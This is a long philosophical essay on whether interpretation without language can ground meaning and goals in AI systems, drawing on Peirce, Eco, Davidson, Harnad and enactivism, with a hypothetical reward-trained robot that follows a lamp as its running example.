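# Whether interpretation without language can ground meaning and goals in AI systems

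## Signs, representation and the problem of grounding meaning

A belief can be about icebergs, a film can be about Paris, and a word can stand for a colour, but an iceberg is not about anything. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note in *Intentionality* that there is little agreement on how to analyse it. Engineers build artificial intelligence systems whose internal states seem to be about chess positions, rooms or people, but it is unclear whether those states mean anything apart from what builders and users read into them. The grounding of these states is whatever connects them to the things they are about. Some theorists hold that nothing has meaning without language, or at least without social convention. Others find meaning in animals and even in single cells, but disagree among themselves about machines.

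### A robot and a lamp

A small, hypothetical wheeled robot has two light sensors, a motor for each wheel and a battery. In one corner of its room is a charging dock with a lamp above it. The designers connect the sensors to the motors through a small neural network and let the robot drive around without a programmed route. Each time it rolls onto the dock, a training program registers a reward and adjusts the network so that the movements leading there become more likely. After some thousands of attempts, the robot drives to the lamp from anywhere in the room, without ever having been given any language.

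The lamp may mean "dock" or "charging here" to the robot, in which case the driving is the evidence. Or light may just strike a sensor and cause current to reach a motor, and the meaning may exist only in the designers' description. Suppose someone carries the lamp to the other end of the room and leaves the dock where it was. The robot drives to the lamp and sits there while its battery runs down. None of its machinery failed, and if it is just a device for driving towards light, it did its job perfectly. Whether it made a mistake by taking the lamp for a sign of the dock depends on what its internal states were about, if they were about anything.

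Dennett and Haugeland point out that nobody can want without wanting something, though the thing need not exist. So if a robot wants to reach a dock, some state of the robot has to be about the dock or about being there. But a machine could register exactly where the dock is and have no tendency to go there. Having goals therefore requires whatever meaning requires, and possibly more.

The example is realistic. The Science Museum Group's *Cybernetic tortoise, developed to help with studies on brain function* describes a machine that William Grey Walter devised at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol as an "artificial animal". It travelled around the floor, avoided obstacles and bright light, and approached moderate light. One of Walter's tortoises returned to its hutch to recharge when its battery ran low. Walter wired these responses in, whereas the invented robot acquires them through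 a history of trial and reward, and on some theories of meaning that difference is decisive.

### Peirce's account of signs

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* illustrates his scheme with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is its object, and the interpretant is the effect on whoever sees the molehill, such as a gardener's understanding that there is a mole about. The molehill can signify a mole because moles make molehills, and its colour and size are not central to this. Peirce's distinctive claim is that the causal connection, though necessary in this case, is not enough. A sign signifies only when it is interpreted, so meaning always involves a sign, an object and an interpretant.

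In one of his definitions, Peirce describes the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", which on a strict reading excludes robots and all nonhuman animals. Jesper Hoffmeyer, a Danish molecular biologist, reads the scheme much more broadly. His field is biosemiotics, which studies living processes as processes of sign interpretation. In *A Biosemiotic Approach to the Question of Meaning* (2010), he says an interpretant can be a movement or a piece of brain activity. When an animal smells smoke and runs, the smoke is the sign, danger is the object, and the running is the interpretant, with no words involved. Hoffmeyer extends this analysis to all living creatures, since all of them must adjust to changing conditions and depend on cues to do so.

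This shows that Peirce's scheme can work without language, but not yet that the animal interprets anything. Hoffmeyer says the animal takes smoke to mean danger, and a sceptic will reply that it may simply run from smoke. Interpreting a signal means responding to it as standing for something else, and the animal's flight alone doesn't establish that it does this.

Peirce also sorted signs by how they connect to their objects. An icon works by likeness, as a portrait does. An index works by a real connection, as a weathercock does when the wind turns it. A symbol, typically a word, works by convention or habit. "Man" and "homme" refer to the same creatures without resembling them. By 1903 Peirce doubted that anyone would find a pure icon or a pure index, and he thought a single sign could combine features of all three.

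The lamp in the robot's room is a mixed case of this sort. It is partly an index, because it stands at the dock. But the designers could have used a buzzer just as well, and the light is linked to charging only by how they arranged the room and by the habit the robot acquired in training. If an acquired habit is enough for a symbol, the lamp is also partly a symbol. Hoffmeyer would resist this argument for animals, since he limits nonhuman species to icons and indices, apart from a few apes that learned symbols through enormous amounts of training.

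### Signals, signs and representations

A signal is a physical event that a system can detect and respond to, whether or not it means anything to the system. Light falling on the robot's left sensor is a signal, but the lamp is a sign of the dock only if something interprets it that way. A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it represents, which determines when it is correct. If some pattern of activity in the robot's network has the content "dock to the left", the pattern is correct when the dock is to the left and incorrect when somebody has moved the lamp there without the dock.

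Writers use "representation" less consistently than these definitions suggest. Nöth (1997), in *Representation in semiotics and in computer science*, found writers in both fields applying the term to the whole sign, to the physical thing that does the signifying, and to the interpretant. The narrower sense is useful because it allows for error, which a bare causal connection does not. The light on the sensor, for example, cannot misrepresent its source. Causes must also exist to have effects, whereas Dennett and Haugeland observe that a belief can be about something that does not exist, such as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought responsible for burning.

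We can easily describe a system as having representations when it may have none. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) makes a related point about rules. He notes that we can interpret a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no explicit representation of that rule. It behaves in accordance with the rule without following it. By the same reasoning, the robot might behave in accordance with "the lamp marks the dock" without containing any state with that content.

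### Original and derived meaning

Even if the robot has states that it makes sense to call representations, we can still ask whether their meaning is the robot's own or comes from people. An encyclopedia contains information only because people wrote it and can read it, so its meaning is derived. A thought about Paris seems to have original meaning, which is meaning a state has in its own right, since nobody else has to read the thought for it to be about Paris. Dennett and Haugeland extend the encyclopedia case step by step. A computer that uses the encyclopedia's text to answer questions is still a tool whose meaning comes from its users. A computer given the goal of winning at chess has states about the current position of the board, but both the goal and the meaning of those states still seem to come from people.

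Dennett and Haugeland's best-known case is an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, and people say the machine made a mistake, although the slug causes that state just as lawfully as the quarter does. According to Dennett and Haugeland, the machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users intend it as one. Suppose the machine is then shipped to Panama, where quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from American quarter stock and fit the same slot. Once its new owners use it to sell drinks for balboas, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If moving the machine and changing its owners' purposes can change which of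 its states are errors, the machine itself does not set the standard of error.

The same objection seems to apply to the lamp-following robot. Its trip to the wrong end of the room may count as a mistake only because its designers intended it to find the dock. But engineers built the vending machine's coin tester to a specification, whereas the robot's network was shaped as the robot drove about, with only the movements that ended at the dock becoming more likely. Perhaps that history gives the robot a standard of error that would still apply if its designers forgot about it. Or perhaps it is only an indirect way of building to a specification, since the designers chose what to reward.

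Nöth takes the first option for a similar machine, an autonomous robot that moves around, avoids obstacles and revises its picture of its surroundings as it learns. The computer scientists Winograd and Flores disagree. They hold that representation exists only in the mind of an observer, and that a program runs the same whether or not anyone views its symbols as standing for things. Nöth agrees with them about programs that only turn signs into other signs, but not about a robot whose contact with real obstacles changes how it will treat obstacles in future. He argues that the result such a robot computes is an interpretant in Peirce's sense, and that the robot therefore represents its environment. He reaches this conclusion partly by using a weaker standard for sign use, one that doesn't require beliefs or desires. That is a legitimate choice, but someone who thinks the vending machine shows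 that all such talk is metaphor will want to know why learning makes it literally true.

Dennett and Haugeland do not endorse the contrast that their example illustrates. They call the case against original meaning in artefacts more a persuasive theme than an argument, and they think the most promising approach is to deny that mental representations have original meaning either. If they are right, brains have no original meaning that the robot lacks, and the sensible question is how the robot's states compare with a brain's.

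### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad gave the problem of borrowed meaning its standard form while arguing against the theory that the mind is a symbol system. Such a system combines and recombines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and an observer can systematically interpret the whole as being about something. Harnad drew on a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by following rules for matching one character to another. People outside receive sensible replies, but Searle knows no Chinese and understands neither the messages nor the replies. Harnad concluded that the meaning of the symbols in such a system is "parasitic" on the meanings in the heads of its interpreters, as it is for the symbols in a book.

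Harnad's own example is learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, whose entries lead to others, without connecting any of them to what they mean. Harnad considers this difficult but not hopeless for someone learning Chinese as a second language, because cryptologists decipher ancient languages by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that this case is closer to the predicament of a machine that has only symbols.

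Harnad's problem resembles Peirce's early account of signs, in which every interpretant is itself a further sign that needs its own interpretant, without end. Peirce accepted this regress, but for Harnad an endless passage from symbol to symbol is the problem. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress stops if enough of a dictionary's defining words get their meaning some other way, and asks how large that grounding vocabulary must be. Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents the problem as a difficulty for systems that process text.

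Defenders of symbolic AI replied that AI systems only had to connect their symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is very nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed grounding symbols in sensory input. A system first forms iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, which let it judge whether two shapes are alike. To recognise a horse as a horse, it also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features, and further symbols can be formed by combining names that are already grounded. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning which features to keep.

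### Why networks face the problem too

A modern neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than manipulating symbols by explicit rules. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. The numbers are therefore less arbitrary than the shapes of Harnad's symbols. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this does not by itself ground the meaning of the vectors. The distances between vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so a system with only those distances still relates words only to other words, not to the things they refer to.

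Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a thought experiment in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, without knowing that they are English or what a coconut is. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Even if neither ever notices, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the people reading them.

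Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that adding a camera would ground a model's words, for a reason that also counts against Harnad's own solution. Linking the word "horse" to a stored sensory pattern only links one internal representation to another, and someone still has to explain how the sensory pattern comes to be about horses. They call this the question of referential grounding and separate it from other senses of grounding, such as the relations of words to one another or the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. Their conclusion about text-only models is more hopeful than that of the octopus argument. In their view, some language models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world even though they process only text, while a model also trained on pictures might not. They claim only that the internal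 states of such models can be about things, and leave open whether the models understand anything.

The objection to the camera also applies to the lamp-following robot. Unlike the octopus, the robot receives light from the room, and its movements change what reaches its sensors next. But the sensors deliver numbers, and the network turns them into other numbers. The glare on the sensor, the lamp, the dock and the current that charges the battery all lie on the causal path, so being connected to them does not settle which one a state inside the robot is about.

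### Training by prediction and by reward

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes these weights automatically. In training by prediction, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of words produces a language model. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the system acts without a correct answer to copy, its surroundings change, and a rule chosen by the designers returns a number, the reward. The program then adjusts the weights to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Since the robot receives its reward only at the dock, the method must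 also give some of the credit to the earlier turns that brought it there.

Developers often combine the two methods, training a language model first by prediction and then by reward, using people's judgements of its answers. The lamp-following robot differs from such a model in its inputs and outputs. A language model takes in text that people wrote to mean something and produces text that people read. An agent trained without text takes in light levels, pixels or joint angles and produces movements, which alter its next input. One can always suspect that any meaning in a language model's states is left over from the people who wrote its training data. That suspicion is much weaker for the robot, because nobody meant anything by the light in its room, but the designers chose its reward, so one can still say that the goal is theirs.

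### The argument in four steps

The case for meaning in such an agent runs as follows.

1. Interpretation does not need language. A system can respond to a signal as standing for something else without words or shared conventions.
2. Interpretation can fix what a state is about, and so when the state is correct and when it is mistaken.
3. Some trained systems interpret signals in this way.
4. Nothing further is required, such as being alive.

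If all four steps hold, some machines have states with their own meaning, and one obstacle to their having their own goals is gone. Each step has mostly different opponents. The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco would reject the first, because he placed the lower threshold of sign use at social convention. Hoffmeyer accepts the first step and bases a theory of biology on it, but he writes about living systems.

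A person could accept that animals and machines interpret signals but still deny the second step, arguing that a response alone doesn't determine whether the signal represents the dock, the lamp or the glare. The best-known attempts to answer this objection are teleosemantic theories, according to which a state's content depends on its function. Experiments can partly test the third step. Researchers can search the robot's network for a state that tracks the dock even when the lamp is elsewhere, alter that state, and see whether the robot turns.

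Opponents of the fourth step may accept all of this, but they hold that meaning requires precariousness. A system is precarious if it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. An animal that fails to find food dies, whereas the robot with a flat battery at the wrong end of the room will work as well as ever once somebody carries it to the dock.

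## Arguments that interpretation requires language or convention

The claim that a system can interpret signals without language has several kinds of opponents. Some study signs and, like Eco, think that convention makes something a sign. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) came to a related view by asking what a creature needs before it can have a belief. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin grant a good deal to creatures without language, but not states that can be true or false. These positions have different weaknesses, and each implies something different about the lamp-following robot.

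### Saussure and Eco on the limits of signs

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913) based his account of signs on words. In the *Course in General Linguistics*, which editors compiled from notes on his lectures, a sign joins a sound pattern to a concept, and the object a word refers to is not part of the sign. No sound is naturally suited to its concept, so a word gets its meaning from its contrasts with other words in the same language. French speakers use "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, whereas English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". Saussure concluded that "mouton" and "sheep" differ in value even when people apply them to the same animal.

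Švantner (2023) points out in *Humanity and Inhumanity of the Sign* that this leaves no room for creatures that do not communicate through language, since whatever they do is only material for language to categorize. The lamp in the robot's room would fail to be a sign for the same reason, because it belongs to no system of contrasting signs and no community maintains its link to the dock. But Saussure was studying languages, and a definition drawn from words gives no reason to think that smoke or footprints work as words do. Švantner reports a similar complaint from Peirce, who thought that the study of signs would make no progress if it took an arbitrary definition as its model.

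Eco was more generous. In *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976) he accepted that smoke and medical symptoms can be signs, although nobody sends them. He still required a convention, and the passages quoted by Nöth (2000), in *Umberto Eco's Semiotic Threshold*, amount to this argument:

1. A sign is something that stands for something else.
2. One thing can stand for another only if a convention allows it to.
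3. Some responses to a stimulus do not depend on any convention.
4. The stimuli behind those responses are therefore not signs.

Eco called this boundary the lower threshold of semiotics. Smoke that you see along with its fire falls below the threshold. Smoke can stand for a fire you can't see, but only if a social rule regularly connects the two. The first doctor to notice that certain red spots go with measles was making an inference, and the spots became a sign of measles once medical treatises had recorded the connection.

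The measles case is awkward for Eco. The first doctor looked at the spots and concluded that the patient had measles, just as later readers of the treatise do. The convention seems to have made an existing sign available to other people, since it is hard to see how publishing the connection could make the spots signify measles if they had signified nothing to the first doctor.

Eco gave other reasons in a 1988 talk in memory of Giorgio Prodi, an Italian cancer researcher who looked for the origins of signs in cells. The talk appeared in English as *Giorgio Prodi and the lower threshold of semiotics* (2018). Eco imagines putting his hand on a hot stove. First he feels pain. Then he has a confused sense that something in front of him is causing it. Finally he thinks "stove", a general category that lets him predict what will happen with other stoves. Eco uses Peirce's term "thirdness" for this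 last stage. He locates interpretation in the space between noticing the cause and applying the category, and he would accept that animals or cells have signs only if somebody showed that they have such a space too.

The space makes choice possible. Someone who knows Morse code can look at a row of dots and dashes and decline to read it as a letter, but molecules in a cell simply join when their shapes fit. For Eco, the genetic code is a description that geneticists devised to explain what cells do, and cells have no awareness of it. He thinks Pavlov's dog doesn't interpret either. When it hears the bell and salivates, it "suffers the cause and secretes the effect". It would be interpreting if, like the clever dog in a Russian joke he recalls, it salivated in order to make a conditioned scientist ring the bell and bring food.

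Eco put the same question to immunologists at a conference in Lucca in 1986. When a T lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell, recognises a foreign molecule, it recruits other lymphocytes to help attack it. Some of the immunologists suggested that the cell was making something like a guess. Eco and the other semioticians asked whether the cell could have done anything else. If the molecule just fitted the cell as a key fits a lock, the cell had no choice and there was no sign. Nöth quotes Eco's paper from that conference, in which Eco refuses to call the behaviour of nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) semiotic because nobody can prove that they can refrain from interpreting.

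Choice and convention are different tests, however, because a convention requires a community and a choice requires only an interpreter with more than one option. In the same talk, Eco counts a hunter reading tracks in a wood as interpreting signs, and a hunter could learn to do that alone. Kull (2018), in *Umberto Eco on the biosemiotics of Giorgio Prodi*, takes choice to be what Eco was really looking for. Eco returned to language because he thought that moving from one stove to stoves in general meant entering the order of language. He gives no argument for this beyond the example, and a dog that has burned its nose on one stove may well avoid others.

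### Peirce's wider account of interpretation

Nöth objects that Eco borrowed Peirce's idea of interpretation but made its criteria stricter. For Peirce, interpretation requires an interaction that involves three things rather than two. When one billiard ball hits another, there is only a cause and an effect. In a three-term interaction, an organism responds to something in its surroundings in relation to something else. Nöth holds that this response must be directed at a goal but requires neither consciousness nor intention. He counts metabolism as interpretation because organisms take in what they need for survival and reject what is unsuitable. He also counts the immune system's detection of foreign molecules, which Eco had explicitly excluded.

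In a 1907 manuscript on pragmatism, Peirce also distinguished three grades of interpretant. An emotional interpretant is a feeling, such as one that music produces in a listener. An energetic interpretant is a muscular or mental effort. When an officer shouts "Ground arms!" and the soldiers bring down the butts of their muskets, their action is the interpretant of the command. Peirce concluded that an interpretant does not have to be mental. A logical interpretant is a general thought or, ultimately, a habit, meaning a readiness to act in a certain way in certain kinds of circumstances.

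So an action can be an interpretant, and the person performing it need not think in words. But the officer's command was in words, so the example does not show that a sign can work without language. Peirce also did not think that every action triggered by a signal interprets it. In the same manuscript, he considers a thermometer connected to a heater to keep the temperature steady, and he notes that we ordinarily call this automatic regulation and contrast it with the action of a sign.

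Nöth also answers the demand for choice. He says Eco considers only what a molecule can do now. A nucleotide has no alternatives today, but there were alternatives during evolution, beginning with mutations, and selection preserved some of them. Kull similarly distinguishes two kinds of automatic response. Some follow directly from the shapes of the molecules, while others are habits or codes left behind by earlier choices. He thinks it makes sense to describe the second kind in terms of signs, even though these responses now run by themselves.

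Part of Nöth's argument applies too widely. He suggests that even an automatic response to a stimulus has three terms, because it is predictable and so involves a general rule, but the fall of a stone is predictable too. His requirement that the response be directed at a goal excludes falling stones, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to explain a machine's goals by first showing that it interprets signals. If interpretation presupposes goals, that explanation is circular. We can avoid the circularity by letting "directed at a goal" mean only that the behaviour reliably tends towards some outcome, but then Peirce's thermometer and heater also meet the requirement.

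Eco's two tests give different results for the robot. By the test of convention, it interprets nothing, because the arrangement that puts the lamp at the dock belongs to the designers and the robot is not a party to it. The test of choice is harder to apply. Once training is over, the network may produce the same movement every time it receives the same input, which makes it look like Eco's lymphocyte. But training selected that movement from many that the robot tried, and Nöth would consider this history relevant. Eco probably wouldn't, since he treats the evolutionary history that interested Prodi as the prehistory of signs.

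Eco says that Prodi would have needed experiments showing that an interpretative choice could have prevented a biological event, and he doubted that anyone could yet show this. We can at least try with a robot. Suppose the robot drives to a lamp when its battery is low and ignores the lamp when its battery is full. The light alone does not compel the movement. A sceptic will say that the light and the battery level together compel it, but something similar may be true of a person who sees a Morse code message and, being tired, decides not to read it. If a choice has to be free of all present causes, people may not make choices either, but a fairly simple machine can make one if the choice only has to depend on more than the signal.

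One can reject the language test without accepting that machines have meaning. Xu, Olteanu and Campbell (2025), in *Dumb intelligence?*, follow Peirce, deny that language sets humans apart, and criticise engineers for measuring intelligence by conversation. But they hold that a computer reworks its data without incorporating what the data are about, and without valuing anything the way an organism does.

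### Davidson on belief and error

Davidson set out his argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He was concerned with propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case, and he called these states thoughts. He did not deny that animals can do complicated things. His argument, adapted here from Roskies's reconstruction in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), runs as follows:

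1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. Having the concept of a belief means grasping that a belief can be mistaken, and so that how things are can differ from how one takes them to be.
4. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp this.
5. A creature without language therefore has no thoughts.

Davidson's best-known example is a dog in a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. The dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, stops at the oak and barks up into its branches. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could easily believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does will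 settle which belief it has. Davidson also argues, as Couto (2022) explains, that a belief about a tree requires many related beliefs, for example that trees have leaves and do not fly. Without some such beliefs, there is no reason to say that the belief is about trees.

Neither of these points shows that the dog lacks beliefs. Roskies observes that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only language can supply them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that creatures think in an internal code, which need not be a language they can speak. The dog may also sort trees in a way that doesn't match any English word. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that we can often make patchy sense of what an animal does and correctly attribute reasons to it, even if those reasons are tied to particular contexts.

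The main argument is about error. We can see that the dog is barking up the wrong tree, but Davidson held that to believe something is to take it to be true, which requires understanding that it might be false. Suppose the cat now jumps down from the maple and the dog runs after it. The dog may have discovered that it was wrong about the oak, or it may simply be chasing a cat that has come into view, without ever having had a belief about the oak. Davidson used surprise to mark the difference. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you are surprised because you notice that your belief was false. He thought that this requires a belief about a belief.

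Davidson connects interpretation to language through what he called triangulation. It addresses the same problem as the example of the robot's glare, lamp and dock, which is how to determine which of a response's many causes the response is about. In a passage that Couto quotes, Davidson describes a teacher and a learner who react both to a situation and to each other's reactions. The cause they share fixes the content of their responses. Without a second person, he says, there would be no grounds for picking one cause over another.

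Murphy's undated course note *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One day a lion turns up in poor light, and one monkey responds as if to a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistaken response, and the two might develop a way of marking such mistakes. A lone monkey that failed to climb a tree would suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could not think that it had made a mistake.

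These monkeys have no language, however, only calls and reactions to calls. Roskies objects more generally that nothing about triangulation seems to require speech rather than some other joint activity. She adds that triangulation cannot be the source of the idea of an objective world. To compare my reaction with yours, I must first take you to be part of the world outside me, so I must already have that idea.

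Roskies also tests the argument against studies of children. In a demanding sense, having the concept of belief means being able to pass a false-belief test, for instance by predicting that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place. On the traditional evidence, children pass at about age four. But two-year-olds tell us what they want and where they think a ball is, so it seems a creature can have beliefs without the concept of belief in this sense. Some researchers think, based on nonverbal tests, that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they are right, the concept does not require language, so one of Davidson's premises is false either way.

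In a weaker sense, having the concept of a belief just means understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, and surprise is evidence of that understanding. Psychologists test infants for surprise by measuring how long they look at something. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy while they watched. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised, and that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them.

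This conclusion is a little hasty. Wynn's infants expected two toys and looked longer when they saw one, but this does not show that they noticed they had been wrong. It is also easy to build a machine that reacts to failed predictions. Networks trained by prediction already learn from mismatches between prediction and outcome, and few people would say that this gives them a concept of belief. If surprise in Davidson's sense requires more than such a mismatch, the looking times do not refute his argument, but if a mismatch is enough, his requirement excludes hardly anything.

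### Perception and aphasia

Tyler Burge offers a more basic reply in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks Davidson confuses what must be true of a creature for it to represent the world with what the creature itself must understand. A creature's perception can be wrong even if the creature has no concept of error. Burge relies on what psychologists call perceptual constancy. When a friend walks away from you, the image on your retina shrinks, but you see a person of constant size getting further away. Your visual system separates a feature of the world from changes in the stimulation of your eyes, and it can get that feature wrong, as in illusions. Many animals without language also show constancies, and vision scientists explain them without appealing to speech.

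Burge does not conclude that every animal with perception has beliefs, because he thinks belief requires something more. So Davidson could still be right about belief even if this objection succeeds. But the objection would refute the broader claim that a creature without language cannot represent anything correctly or incorrectly, which is the claim that matters for the robot. Burge's criterion is also more useful than Davidson's for assessing the robot. If the robot only turns towards whichever sensor is receiving more light, by Burge's standards it registers stimulation but does not perceive anything. If its network keeps track of where the lamp is as the robot turns and the brightness changes, it is doing at least part of what Burge looks for in animals.

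*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence from brain damage on whether thinking uses language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic and reason about causes. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal tested one such man, who had lost most of his grammar but still passed false-belief tests. Brain imaging of healthy people is consistent with these cases, since the areas that respond to language respond little during many kinds of reasoning.

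These findings are strong evidence that people do not think only in the sentences of a public language. They are weaker evidence against Davidson, because the patients had all acquired a language before they lost it. Someone could learn through conversation that beliefs may be false and keep that understanding after a stroke. Deaf children who grow up without access to a language are a better test, and Fedorenko and her colleagues note that such children can still reason and learn a great deal about the world. But these children also gesture to the people around them, which might be enough for triangulation. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found some support for Davidson's view among deaf adults in Nicaragua who used an early form of a new sign language. The adults had few signs for mental states and did badly on false-belief tests, but improved after learning more of those signs.

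On Roskies's reading, Davidson's argument implies that an agent trained without language has no thoughts. The robot waiting at the wrong end of the room would then be mistaken only from our point of view. It would lack thoughts because it has never interpreted anyone, not because it is a machine. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson leaves open whether the way computers come into existence is all that prevents them from being rational.

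Couto defends a milder reading, on which Davidson claimed only that we can never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. Saying that the dog believes its owner is home helps us predict what the dog will do, but predictive success does not show that the dog literally has the belief. On this reading, we could never settle whether the robot has beliefs either, even though engineers can inspect every connection in its network. Couto notes that Davidson considered the study of the brain irrelevant to understanding language and mind. He would have had the same reason to dismiss the study of a network, since a list of internal states does not indicate which of their many causes they are about.

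### Hutto and Myin's hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin belong to a movement called enactivism, which explains minds through the way organisms actively engage with their surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they set out what they call the hard problem of content. Scientists often say that a brain state carries information about something, and they go on to speak as if the state represented that thing. Hutto and Myin think that this step is a mistake. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the age of the tree, so we can use the rings to find out how old it is, but the rings do not claim that the tree is eighty years old. They cannot be right or wrong about its age. The argument can be set out like this:

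1. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it is correct.
2. The fact that a state covaries with something does not give it such conditions.
3. Creatures that do not take part in shared practices with public symbols have nothing else that could give their states such conditions.
4. The states of such creatures therefore have no content.

The claim that covariation is not enough for meaning is hard to dispute, because a bare causal connection does not allow for misrepresentation. Most philosophers who believe in mental representation accept this and look for a further condition.

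The dispute is about whether a response can have content without social practices. Hutto and Myin accept that a response can have a biological function and that evolution can set up a creature to respond to some things and not others, but they deny that this gives the response content. Selection favours responses that succeed with certain objects, but it does not settle how the creature takes those objects to be. Davidson's question about the dog also arises here, because a history of successful encounters with oaks that were also the oldest trees in sight does not favour one description over the other. Defenders of functional theories answer that a history of selection does set a standard of correctness.

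In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin argue that creatures without language have a basic kind of intentionality that does not involve content. An animal can be directed at food or a predator, flexibly and skilfully, without any internal state that represents the food as being in a certain place. On their view, content first appears in communities whose members make claims using public symbols and hold one another to standards for using them. Children acquire it as they learn to take part in these practices.

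Critics can ask how the first such community began, since its founders had no contentful states and so had to correct one another without being able to think that anyone was wrong. Hutto and Myin reply that creatures directed at the same things can shape one another's behaviour, and that norms for using symbols can grow out of this gradually. That may be so, but if correction without content can produce content when many creatures correct one another, we need a reason why it could never do so when a training program repeatedly corrects a single machine. The best reason available to them is that members of a community can disagree about what is correct, whereas the machine either receives a reward or doesn't, and cannot dispute the result.

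On this view, then, the lamp-following robot could have at most direction without content. It might be directed at the dock if a history of training can stand in for a history of evolution, but Hutto and Myin's remarks about living creatures do not settle whether it can. When somebody moves the lamp, the robot fails to reach the dock, but no state inside it has become false. Suppose researchers found a pattern in the network that follows the dock's position, and showed that altering the pattern makes the robot turn. Hutto and Myin could accept both results and describe them as covariation and control rather than content.

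## The difference between interpreting a signal and reacting to it

If a system can interpret signals without language, something else has to separate interpretation from ordinary cause and effect. Stones warm up in the sun and iron rusts in damp air, and neither of them interprets anything. Peirce said that interpretation relates three things and a mere effect only two, but this is hard to apply, since we can't just look at a process and count its terms. Four more concrete tests suggest themselves:

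1. Discrimination: the system responds differently to different signals.
2. Error: its response can be mistaken.
3. History: its response depends on its own state or past as well as on the signal.
4. Benefit: its response serves the system.

Discrimination alone excludes almost nothing as a test of interpretation, because even litmus paper passes it by turning red in acid and blue in alkali. A very simple device can also pass a weak version of each of the other tests, although they look stricter.

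### A thermostat, a bacterium and a robot

A thermostat discriminates between a cold room and a warm one. It also seems to make mistakes, such as keeping the furnace off in a freezing room because someone has put a candle under it. But the people who want a warm room set the standard here, as the owners of the vending machine did. Most thermostats even depend on their history in a small way. A thermostat might start the furnace at 19 degrees and stop it at 21 to avoid constant switching, so whether the furnace is running at 20 degrees depends on which limit the room reached last. The thermostat clearly fails only the test of benefit, since it will last just as long if the room stays cold.

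The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning long helical filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run, typically for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell cannot steer towards food and can only change how long it runs before the next tumble.

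To steer usefully, the bacterium has to detect whether conditions are improving. It is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the concentration of an attractant differs very little between its two ends, and it compares concentrations over time instead. Receptors on its surface bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate, which makes tumbles less likely. Enzymes slowly modify the receptors in a way that cancels this effect, so the extent of the modification reflects the concentration over the past few seconds. When binding increases, the modification lags behind and the run continues. In a constant concentration, even a high one, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the source.

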